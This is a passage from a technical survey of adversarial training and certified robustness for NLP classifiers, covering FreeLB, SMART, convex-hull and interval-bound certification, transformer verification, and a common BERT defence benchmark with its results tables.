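The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the $\ell_2$ length of all the entries laid end to end. After the last round the parameters move once, with learning rate $\tau$:

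$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\, g_K.$$

Because the parameters stay fixed during the $K$ rounds, no gradient is stale. The update averages the loss over $K$ perturbed copies of each example, as if the batch were $K$ times larger, hence the name Free Large-Batch. By contrast, projected gradient descent trains only on the final copy. Zhu and colleagues argue that training at several distances from the original text should improve generalisation, but this is an intuition they draw from a theorem about other models.

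| Method | Full passes per batch | Parameter updates | Points that shape the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, $K$ steps | $K+1$ | 1 | The last one |
| "Free" training, $m$ repeats | $m$ | $m$ | Each point in turn, with changing parameters |
| YOPO, $m$ repeats of $n$ cheap updates | $m$ | 1 | The end of each repeat |
| FreeLB, $K$ rounds | $K$ | 1 | The random start and the first $K-1$ steps |

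FreeLB never uses the perturbation it computes in the last round. Four of the eight tasks with listed settings use $K = 2$, so for those tasks the model trains only on a random perturbation and on a point one gradient step away from it. Unlike Miyato and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues did not normalise the embeddings. They also did not change the extra vectors a transformer uses to mark each token's position.

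### One dropout mask for all the steps

RoBERTa is usually fine-tuned with dropout. Engineers seldom combine dropout with adversarial training, and FreeLB shows why the combination needs care. If every pass draws a new mask (the selection of units to switch off), each gradient step attacks a slightly different network. The perturbation that did the most damage under the old mask may do little under the new one. A similar problem occurs in "free" training.

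Zhu and colleagues therefore draw one mask per batch and keep it for all $K$ rounds. The mask still changes between batches, so dropout keeps its usual effect. They tested the change by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on three small tasks: RTE (whether one text follows from another), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same). The table gives medians of five runs that differed only in their random seed, with standard deviations in brackets.

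| Fine-tuning method | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.61 (1.67) | 67.57 (1.30) | 90.69 (0.54) |
| YOPO, three repeats of two updates | 87.05 (1.36) | 70.40 (0.91) | 90.44 (0.62) |
| FreeLB, new mask each round | 87.14 (1.29) | 69.31 (1.16) | 90.93 (0.66) |
| FreeLB, same mask throughout | 88.13 (1.21) | 71.12 (0.90) | 91.42 (0.72) |

On CoLA, holding the dropout mask fixed accounts for about half of FreeLB's improvement. To compare FreeLB with YOPO, the team treated the whole first transformer block as YOPO's first layer, so that YOPO's low-compute updates would not be equivalent to one longer step. FreeLB still performed better, though the gap seemed to narrow on other tasks when YOPO took larger steps.

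### SMART: smoother outputs and smaller updates

A model with hundreds of millions of parameters can fit a few thousand fine-tuning examples perfectly and lose general knowledge in the process. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds two restraints to fine-tuning to reduce this overfitting.

The first is a smoothness penalty on the model's output $f(x;\theta)$:

$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

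Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, $x_i$ the embedded text and $\tilde{x}_i$ its perturbed version. For classification, $\ell_s$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The penalty is the one from virtual adversarial training, with a symmetric divergence and a max-norm bound. The number of steps is adjustable, but the published experiments used one step and a radius of 0.00001.

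The second restraint, a proximal term, limits how far each update can move the model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{F}(\theta) + \mu\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\tilde{\theta}_t)\big).$$

It measures distance by changes in output, so the parameters can move freely as long as the predictions on training texts stay similar. The reference point $\tilde{\theta}_t$ is a slow-moving average of past parameters. The experiments used only one optimiser step per iteration, so if the reference were the current model, the divergence would start at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero, and the term would have no effect.

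On RTE, SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. Accuracy was 70.8% without the adversarial penalty and 71.2% without the proximal term. The RTE development set has only 277 examples, so the three SMART versions differ by at most one answer, and either component alone produced nearly all of the gain. On MNLI, a much larger entailment task, the adversarial penalty contributed more than the proximal term. Accuracy was 84.5% for BERT, 85.6% for the full method, 84.8% without the penalty and 85.4% without the proximal term.

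### The GLUE results of 2019

FreeLB improved overall scores on GLUE, the standard benchmark at the time, which covers nine language-understanding tasks. BERT-base rose from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. RoBERTa had already passed the human baseline of 87.1 without FreeLB. Both RoBERTa scores come from ensembles, which combine several models' predictions, and FreeLB's ensemble used seven models per task.

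The overall scores come without a spread across seeds, but repeated runs on individual tasks indicate the noise. The gain of 3.55 points on CoLA is well outside that noise. On RTE the gain of 2.52 is about one and a half times the standard deviation of ordinary fine-tuning, and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the gain of 0.23 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.3. Zhu and colleagues also chose the radius, step size and number of steps separately for each task, which gave FreeLB more chances to do well than ordinary fine-tuning had. With FreeLB, BERT-base lost 1.3 points of accuracy on the MRPC test set.

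FreeLB now serves mainly as a baseline. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still runs it with the original radii, from 0.15 to 0.6. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on separating an argument's logic from its subject matter, reports the same score, 57.53, for a configuration with FreeLB and one with a KL penalty that requires less compute. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model.

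### Why clean accuracy rises on text and falls on images

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unmodified images. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, seven-step adversarial training reduced this accuracy from 95.01% to 87.25% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 78.84% to 59.87% on the harder CIFAR-100. Since 2016, adversarial training has mostly made text classifiers more accurate on unmodified text.

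Jiang and colleagues favour overfitting as the explanation, which fits the larger gains seen where labelled data is scarce. SMART added 7.7 points to BERT-base on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, and 1.1 on MNLI, which has 393,000. Cohen and colleagues also saw larger gains with less data. But scarce data can't fully explain when adversarial training helps. The low-data gains of Cohen and colleagues nearly vanished when all the parameters were trainable, and accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 even though it has far fewer training examples (50,000) than MNLI.

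The strength of the perturbations explains more. The attack on CIFAR-10 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to zero, so a network trained to withstand it has to be very different. The text perturbations are much weaker. Zhu and colleagues ran 2,000 steps of projected gradient descent around development examples, and for an ordinary RoBERTa the worst perturbation raised the loss by a median of 0.0005 on RTE and 0.010 on MRPC. FreeLB reduced these figures to 0.0003 and 0.0036. They kept only examples that every model classified correctly, and shrank the radius until the FreeLB model withstood the search, so typical examples were probably less stable than these figures suggest, but the difference from CIFAR-10 is still very large. Strong perturbations of text also reduce clean accuracy. In the banking experiments described earlier, adversarial training with a radius ten times larger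 gave worse accuracy than no adversarial training.

Pretraining may matter as well. Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning causes "representational collapse", in which a model loses general features that its current task does not need. An image network trained from random weights has no such features to lose. To test the idea, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on film-review sentiment, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst results on all six. SMART did better, and their own random-noise method did better still. Representational collapse would also explain why SMART's proximal term works almost as well alone on RTE, since it too keeps the model near where it started.

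If the benefit comes from preservation, the perturbations do not have to be worst-case. *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* (2022) argues that random noise is preferable because it is closer to the errors in real data, and robustness to natural errors can conflict with robustness to adversarial ones.

Stronger pretrained models also seem to gain less. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, trained three models with projected gradient descent on SST-2. Clean accuracy rose from 91.54% to 92.64% for BERT and from 93.79% to 94.29% for RoBERTa, but fell from 95.22% to 94.67% for DeBERTa.

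### Do the adversarial examples cause the gains?

*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tried adversarial training on a wider range of tasks and found that the gains were far from general. Its table for BERT-base includes MNLI, answering questions about dialogues (DREAM), choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) and exam-style reading comprehension (RACE).

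| Training method | MNLI | DREAM | HellaSwag | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 63.0 | 39.4 | 65.3 |
| Projected gradient descent | 85.2 | 63.8 | 36.0 | 63.0 |
| FreeLB | 85.5 | 64.1 | 39.8 | 62.8 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 64.5 | 39.2 | 63.3 |
| Perturbations aimed at the encoder | 85.3 | 66.0 | 40.5 | 68.0 |

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. A fine-tuned BERT consists of a pretrained encoder, which turns each token into a vector that reflects its context, and a small, newly added classifier. They measured how much the perturbations raised the loss and how far they moved the encoder's output vectors. On MNLI and film-review sentiment, adversarial perturbations raised the loss and moved the vectors. On DREAM and HellaSwag, they raised the loss sharply but moved the vectors little more than random noise did. On these two tasks, the attack exploited weaknesses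 in the new classifier, and training on it left the encoder almost unchanged.

That pattern rests on four tasks, so they tested it by changing the attack. Their version, CreAT, searches for the perturbation

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon}\; D(\delta) - \tau\, S\big(h(x),\, h(x + \delta)\big),$$

where $D$ is the divergence between the model's prediction and the right label, $h$ is the encoder's output, $S$ is the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed outputs, and the weight $\tau$ sets how much the search concentrates on the encoder. With the same model and the same radius, it beat ordinary training on every task in the table.

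Adversarial examples can improve a model, but a high loss doesn't reliably indicate which ones will. Results also depend on settings such as the step size. On HellaSwag, FreeLB scored 39.8 with a step size of 0.001 but 36.6 with 0.1, which was worse than ordinary training.

Newer results on generative models are equally uneven. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-1B on 200 examples from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The share of exactly correct answers was 58.92% with ordinary training, 59.72% with random noise, 57.00% with FreeLB and 52.64% with SMART. On questions about tweets, with the larger LLaMA-2-7B, FreeLB raised the score from 68.09 to 76.57, while random noise reached only 69.34 and SMART again did worse than ordinary training. Random noise therefore can't account for FreeLB's gain on the tweet questions, but the mixed results also contradict the 2019 claim that adversarial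 training generally improves language models.

### Robust overfitting

A model can also overfit the perturbations. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) trained BERT-base on SST-2 for up to 100 epochs with FreeLB and two related methods, TAVAT and InfoBERT, all using ten gradient steps. The loss under attack fell to about zero on the training set within a few epochs, but rose on the test set almost from the start.

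The models' robustness did not carry over to new texts. This is not catastrophic overfitting, because the test attack also used ten steps. Zhu and Rao attacked the training texts again from new random starting points and found that the FreeLB and TAVAT models still resisted almost perfectly. They concluded that the models had memorised the adversarial training data. Since the starting points were new, the models must have learned more than a fixed list of perturbations, but what they learned was specific to the training texts. Their robustness also depended on the strength of the attack, because accuracy on those texts began to drop once the attack took more than about ten steps.

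Standard remedies for overfitting did little. Moderate dropout lowered the test loss under attack without stopping its rise, and very heavy dropout stopped the rise but left accuracy low throughout. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, failed as well. What worked was flooding, which replaces the training loss $J_0$ with

$$J = |J_0 - b| + b.$$

Flooding trains the model as usual while the loss is above a chosen level $b$. If the loss falls below $b$, the gradient changes sign and training pushes the loss back up, so the model never fits its adversarial examples perfectly. With $b = 0.1$, the test loss under attack stayed low for all three methods. Flooding did not reliably help against attacks that change words. Under TextFooler, it raised the accuracy of the FreeLB model from 8.94% to 11.93% but lowered that of the TAVAT model from 14.56% to 11.24%.

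Fine-tuning rarely lasts 100 epochs, and Jiang and colleagues stopped after six at most. But test loss began to rise within the first ten epochs, so shorter runs can also be affected, and the last saved version of a model may not be the most robust. Wang and Lin likewise attribute the limited success of embedding perturbations to overfitting to particular attack patterns, and prefer methods that make a model less confident. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports a related failure in models that match images with text. Their loss under attack was higher on new classes than on those used in training, at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and over runs of 50 to 200 epochs.

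## Relaxations built from the words an attacker may use

A ball around a word's embedding extends equally far in every direction, but the word's near-synonyms are not spread evenly around it. A small ball leaves some of them out, and a ball large enough to hold them all also includes unrelated words. Sato and colleagues directed their perturbations towards real words but still limited their length. In other methods, the defender lists a set $S(x_i)$ of permitted replacements for each word $x_i$, including $x_i$ itself, and builds the search region from their embeddings. This is a continuous relaxation because it replaces the choice among separate words with a search over a continuous set of vectors.

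*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) adapts the lists of Alzantot and colleagues, which allow each word up to eight replacements. The replacements are the word's nearest neighbours among word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Even with these short lists, the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ possible versions, far too many to test one by one.

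### The hull, the box and the ball

The classifier in the earlier example has weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and gives the word at $(1, 1)$ a logit of 1.4. Suppose an attacker may replace this word with $a$, at $(0.2, 1.1)$, or $b$, at $(0.8, 0.7)$. The classifier gives $a$ a logit of 1.0 and $b$ a logit of 1.04.

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the permitted embeddings, which here is a triangle with the three words at its corners. Every point in it is a weighted average of them:

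$$\hat v(x_i) = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the $j$-th word in $S(x_i)$ and $v$ gives its embedding. The box is the smallest rectangle around the three words with sides parallel to the axes. It runs from 0.2 to 1 in the first number and from 0.7 to 1.1 in the second.

| Region | Lowest logit | Where it occurs | Contains $a$? | Contains $b$? |
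|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 1.0 | $(0.2, 1.1)$, the word $a$ | Yes | Yes |
| Box | 0.68 | $(0.2, 0.7)$, no word | Yes | Yes |
| Ball of radius 0.5 | 0.9 | $(0.7, 0.6)$, no word | No | Yes |

The hull's minimum of 1.0 is exact in this case, because $a$ has that score and no permitted word scores lower. A linear score over a triangle is always lowest at a corner, and the corners are words. A deep network's score may be lower somewhere between the words than at any of them. Its minimum over the hull would still be a valid guarantee, but a gradient search only finds a low-scoring point and can't prove that no other point scores lower.

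The box's lower limit also holds for every permitted word, but it is pessimistic because it comes from a corner that combines the first number of $a$ with the second number of $b$. If the classifier subtracted 0.8 from every score, the original word would score 0.6 and its worst substitute 0.2, so all three words would count as positive. But the box's lower limit would be −0.12, so the defender could not certify the text.

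The ball's minimum applies to every vector within 0.5 of the original, including $b$, but not to $a$, which is 0.81 away. $a$ happens to score above 0.9, but a word at $(0.52, 0.36)$ would be about as far away and score only 0.6. Enlarging the ball to include $a$ lowers its minimum to 0.59, which is worse than the box's.

The box wastes little space in two dimensions, but Dong, Ji and colleagues point out that the wasted volume can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions (*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, 2021). They argue for the hull because it is the smallest convex region that contains every substitute.

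### Training inside the hull

The method of Dong and colleagues, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), searches over the weights $w_{ij}$. Since these must stay non-negative and sum to 1, the search works on unrestricted numbers $\hat w_{ij}$ and converts them with the softmax function:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\hat w_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(\hat w_{ik})}.$$

Whatever values $\hat w$ takes, the result lies inside the hull, so no projection is necessary. Ten optimiser steps then raise the loss.

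Left to itself, this search tends to end at a blend of several words, which nobody can type. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty for spreading the weights. For a text of $n$ words it solves

$$\max_{\hat w}\; L - \alpha\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(w_i), \qquad H(w_i) = -\sum_j w_{ij} \log w_{ij}.$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one word has all the weight and largest when the weights are equal (1.10 for three words), so the penalty pushes each perturbed embedding towards a single substitute.

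Without the penalty, a convolutional network, which reads a text a few words at a time, had 75.1% accuracy on IMDB under the attack of Alzantot and colleagues. It had 61.6% under PWWS, an attack that replaces the most influential words first. With $\alpha = 10$, these figures rose to 78.2% and 75.7%. With $\alpha = 15$, accuracy under PWWS rose further, to 78.3%, but accuracy under the Alzantot attack fell to 76.1%. Dong and colleagues explain that a search held too close to single words no longer finds strong enough perturbations.

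ASCC also trains the embeddings differently from Miyato and colleagues' method, which perturbs a word's own embedding and leaves its synonyms unchanged. In ASCC, the perturbed vector is a sum of the substitutes' embeddings, so each update adjusts all of them. To see how much this mattered, Dong and colleagues froze the trained embeddings in a new LSTM and trained the rest of it normally. Its accuracy under attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% using GloVe, a standard set of pretrained word vectors. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 84.1%, compared with 88.5% using GloVe. For this model, most of the robustness came from the embeddings. Full ASCC training of BERT lowered accuracy on unaltered text more, from 92.2% to 77.5%, while raising accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2%.

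Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) starts from random points in the hull (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*). It draws each point's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Parameters close to zero put almost all the weight on one word, while very large parameters make the weights nearly equal, so the point lies near the average of all the words. From each random point, a gradient search moves through the hull to raise the loss, and the model trains on every point along the way.

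DNE also uses random points after training, when it classifies 16 randomly blended versions of a text and combines the predictions. But if an attacker has already replaced a word with $a$, the classifier blends $a$ with the synonyms of $a$, some of which may not be synonyms of the original word. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on a wider hull that includes synonyms of synonyms, with smaller weights. In their ablation on IMDB, the complete method kept 75.4% accuracy under the strongest attack. Accuracy fell to 30.4% without the wider hull, 40.8% without the gradient search and 66.0% with only one blended version at test time. Clean accuracy changed by less than two points in every case.

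### Propagating a box through the layers

ASCC and DNE are tested with attacks, but a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, demonstrated this with a character-level sentiment classifier. They trained it adversarially on HotFlip, the gradient-guided attack, and allowed up to three typing errors per sentence, each replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The classifier's accuracy was 74.9% under HotFlip but 25.8% when they tried every permitted combination of errors, up to 1.4 million for one sentence. HotFlip missed, for example, "sern" for "seen" in "you've seen them a million times".

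Interval bound propagation gives a guarantee without trying the combinations. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, starting in the version of Jia and colleagues with the box around each word's substitutes:

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{s \in S(x_i)} v(s)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{s \in S(x_i)} v(s)_j.$$

For a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $c$, the calculation is easiest with the box's centre $\mu$ and radius $r$, as in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026):

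$$\mu' = W\mu + c, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. In the example, the centre is $(0.6, 0.9)$ and the radius $(0.4, 0.2)$. The new centre is 1.08 and the new radius 0.40, so the logit lies between 0.68 and 1.48.

If an activation function always increases, applying it to the lower and upper limits of its input gives the limits of its output. LSTMs and attention layers also multiply varying numbers and apply softmax, so Jia and colleagues derived limits for both operations. The smallest and largest possible values of a product are among the four products of its factors' limits. A softmax output is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits. If the right label's lowest possible logit exceeds every other label's highest, no combination of permitted words can change the prediction.

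The share of test examples that pass this check is the certified accuracy. True robust accuracy can't be lower than this or higher than the accuracy under any particular attack. For an ordinary convolutional network on IMDB, the two limits were 0.1% and 7.9%. Jia and colleagues then trained the network to lower the worst loss that the intervals allow,

$$\min_\theta\; (1-\kappa)\, L + \kappa\, L_{\text{upper}},$$

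where $\kappa$ sets the weight of this upper limit. Certified accuracy rose to 74.2% and accuracy under attack to 75.0%, which leaves less than a point of doubt. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. An epoch of training took two to four times as long as usual, but certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

Part of this success came from reshaping the embeddings. Jia and colleagues passed the pretrained vectors through a learned layer before computing the boxes, so training could move each word's substitutes into positions that a box fits closely. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the development reviews.

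Huang and colleagues passed each corner of the hull through the first linear layer before taking the lowest and highest results, so they did not need the first box. In the example, this raises the lower limit from 0.68 to 1.0 because the box's empty corner at $(0.2, 0.7)$ is left out of the calculation.

They also allowed at most $\delta$ substitutions per sentence. If two substitutions shift the sentence vector $x$ by $d_1$ and $d_2$, making both gives $x + d_1 + d_2$, which lies halfway between $x + 2d_1$ and $x + 2d_2$. Multiplying the shift from each single substitution by $\delta$ and taking the hull of the results therefore covers every allowed combination, with one corner per substitution instead of one per combination. The character classifier trained on these bounds was right on every permitted version of 73.1% of sentences, compared with 25.8% after adversarial training. Its clean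 accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 79.0% after adversarial training.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

A box records the range of each number but not how the numbers vary together. Each layer therefore has to allow for combinations that never occur, and the next layer adds its own excess. Researchers who study interval arithmetic call this the wrapping effect. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, illustrate it with the matrix

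$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns every vector by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length. Suppose the possible inputs fill a square that extends 1 from its centre in each direction. After ten multiplications by $U$ they fill a square that extends only 0.19. The absolute weights in each row add up to 1.2, however, so the propagated box grows by a fifth at every step and ends up extending 6.2, which is 32 times too far.

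A recurrent network adds a step for every word, and each step can loosen the box. Jia and colleagues certified 63.0% of reviews with an LSTM, 11 percentage points fewer than with the convolutional network. But Xie and Alanwar show that long inputs do not always cause this loosening. Mamba, a newer type of sequence model, multiplies each number in its internal state by a non-negative factor without mixing the numbers, so carrying a box from word to word adds no looseness beyond what comes from computing each word's factors. In Xie and Alanwar's trained LSTM-like models, by contrast, the boxes grew to their full width after a few dozen tokens.

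Other researchers bound how steeply the output can change. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) proposed this as an alternative to interval bounds, calling them overly conservative. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added a bound on curvature. If $M_j$ is the steepest possible slope along input $j$ and $T_{jk}$ bounds the second derivatives, a shift $d$ changes the output by at most

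$$\sum_j M_j |d_j| + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{jk} |d_j| |d_k|.$$

In the example, $T$ is zero and the bound for $a$ is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.56$. This guarantees a logit of at least 0.84, a tighter bound than the box gives. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% certified accuracy on the Yahoo dataset, a large gain over slope bounds alone. But the curvature term can't tighten the formula, because $M$ holds everywhere in the region and the first sum is therefore already a valid bound. Any gain must come from how the curvature penalty changes the network during training.

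### Certifying transformers

Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the perturbed words, and because every output depends on every position. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and got no usable result.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, replaced the two constant limits with two linear functions of the perturbed embeddings. These preserve some of the information about how numbers vary together, so opposite effects can cancel. For a product $xy$, with lower limits $\ell_x$ and $\ell_y$, the inequality $(x - \ell_x)(y - \ell_y) \ge 0$ rearranges to

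$$xy \;\ge\; \ell_y x + \ell_x y - \ell_x \ell_y,$$

which is linear in $x$ and $y$. An upper limit follows in the same way.

They tested small transformers on Yelp reviews, perturbing one word at a time within an $\ell_2$ ball. The table gives the average radius each method could certify for ten reviews, next to the distance to the nearest real word that changed the prediction.

| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest damaging word |
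|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The proofs became weaker as the models got deeper, but the models did not become more fragile, since the nearest damaging word stayed about as far away. Each added layer cut the interval radius by a factor of several hundred or more, and the linear radius by a factor of two or three. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, which they considered too difficult to bound tightly.

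In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) bounded products more tightly. Starting from the upper limits of $x$ and $y$ gives a second linear bound, which is tighter in another part of the range. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid, so they used gradient steps to find the best weights. For six-layer models, this enlarged the certified radius by up to 3.6 times, but the average time per sentence from a standard film-review collection rose from 11 seconds to 974. They also certified TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. All these results are for changes to a single word.

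Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and certifies the result of the vote when the margin is large enough. It uses only the model's outputs, not its layers, so it works with any architecture, but it certifies the vote and not the model's answer to a single text. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models using 1,000 versions of each input with randomly substituted words, which takes a lot of computation for a model of that size.

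### Relaxing the choice among all tokens

An attacker can also search the entire vocabulary instead of a list of allowed words. The attacker replaces the one-hot vector $z$ in $Vz$ with a probability vector $p$, and the model receives the blended embedding $Vp$. As in ASCC, a softmax over unrestricted scores $\phi$ keeps $p$ valid while gradient steps raise the loss. The search region is the convex hull of every embedding in the vocabulary, including those of antonyms, so the attacker has to add penalties for changes of meaning and bad grammar.

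The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to make the blends resemble real choices:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp\big((\phi_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big((\phi_m + g_m)/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_k = -\log(-\log u_k),$$

where each $u_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Token $k$ receives the largest share with exactly the probability that an ordinary softmax of $\phi$ would give it. The temperature $\tau$ controls the blending. Near zero, almost all the weight goes to one token, but the gradients become erratic. At high temperatures the gradients are smooth, but the blend is far from any token.

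The attacker eventually has to turn the weights back into words, usually by taking the token with the most weight at each position. This step can undo the attack. Suppose the search in the example ends with weights of 0.4 on the original word, 0.35 on $a$ and 0.25 on $b$. The blend has a logit of 1.17, but the original word has the most weight, so choosing it returns the logit to 1.4.

In a linear classifier, at least one of the blended words does as much damage as the blend, so the attacker can use that word instead. This is not guaranteed in a deep network. For example, the logit might be $1 - 5t(1-t)$ at a fraction $t$ of the way from one word to another. Both words score 1, but the midpoint scores −0.25, so the search would find a successful attack that no text can reproduce. In a long text, the small errors at each position also combine. When the chosen tokens are converted to ordinary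 text, the tokenizer may split that text into different tokens.

Attackers can reduce the error by gradually lowering the temperature, or by penalising entropy as ASCC does. They can also draw several complete texts from the final probabilities and test each on the model, which at least ensures that any success they report is real. HotFlip avoids blends by using the gradient to estimate the effect of each whole-word swap, but Dong and colleagues note that such local estimates often miss the worst case.

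### Whether the defender must know the attacker's list

A guarantee about the words in $S(x_i)$ covers only those words. Bouri and colleagues object that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym list, which is often unrealistic. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) classifies defences partly by whether they need such a list. DNE and the method of Jia and colleagues both need one.

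One response is to train on a longer list of words than the attacker is likely to use. Jia and colleagues trained on all of a word's neighbours, while their test attacker could use only those that a language model scored as plausible in context. DNE also widens the list by including synonyms of synonyms. This covers an attacker who uses only part of the defender's list, but not one who uses a different dictionary.

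At the extreme, a defender could give all linked synonyms the same embedding, so that swapping them would have no effect. Jia and colleagues found that this put 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". When Dong and colleagues tested a grouping defence on IMDB, its accuracy was 71.3% with or without an attack, while ASCC reached 82.5% on unaltered reviews and 79.0% under attack.

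Liu and colleagues certify a ball, which requires no list of the words an attacker may use, but the ball must be large enough to include the words an attacker would choose. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the certified radius for three layers was about 7% of the distance to the nearest damaging word. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) limits the number of characters an attacker may insert, delete or replace. This limit suits misspellings better than synonyms, which often share few letters with the original word.

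An advantage of a list over a radius is that people can read it and dispute its entries. They should do so, because a list can also be too permissive. If it allows "urge" for "recommend", or an antonym for any word, the defender trains the model to ignore a difference that matters, and the certificate guarantees that the model will ignore it.

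## Whether embedding robustness carries over to changed words

A defender who doesn't know which words an attacker will use can't build a hull or a box from them, so the defender uses a ball around the original embeddings and hopes that a model that answers correctly everywhere in the ball will also answer correctly when a word is replaced by one whose embedding lies inside it. This reasoning is sound for a single replaced word, because moving its embedding from $v$ to $v'$ with $\|v' - v\|_2 \le \epsilon$ is one of the perturbations the model can withstand.

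Embedding robustness may not carry over to real attacks, because many near-synonyms lie outside the ball. Attackers also change several words at once. If the radius applies to the whole text, it has to cover the combined distance, which is $d\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ replacements, each at a distance $d$. An attacker who may change a tenth of a 208-word review can replace 20 words, so the radius has to be about 4.5 times what one replacement requires.

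A perturbation has one column for each token of the original text, so it can't represent inserted or deleted words, which change the number of tokens. Even swapping a word for a synonym can change that number, because the tokenizer may split a rarer synonym into pieces.

The model may also be less stable inside the ball than it seems. Training lowers the loss only at the points that the inner maximisation finds, and a weak search misses points where the loss is higher. But training may also make the model rely less on any single word, which would help against swaps well outside the ball. Only tests with real attacks can show whether the robustness carries over to changed words.

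### A common test for BERT

Until 2021, each team tested its defence under attack settings of its own choosing. *Searching for an Effective Defender* put the main defences for BERT through the same attacks, with four limits on the attacker:

- The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, according to an automatic sentence encoder.
- Each word has at most 50 candidate replacements.
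- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in a news item from the AGNEWS collection, or 10% of an IMDB review.
- The attacker may query the model at most 50 times per word of text, or about 10,400 times for an average review.

Without such limits, some attacks replace every word in a sentence, and almost no model withstands unlimited queries. Longer candidate lists also include more words that aren't synonyms. The benchmark's team chose 50 candidates because adding more hardly lowered BERT's accuracy. They also hid the attacker's synonym list from the defenders, who had to build their own from different word vectors.

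The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts and under two attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack takes its candidate replacements from the words BERT predicts would fit the sentence.

| Defence of BERT (2021) | AGNEWS: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Training on attacked texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
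| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

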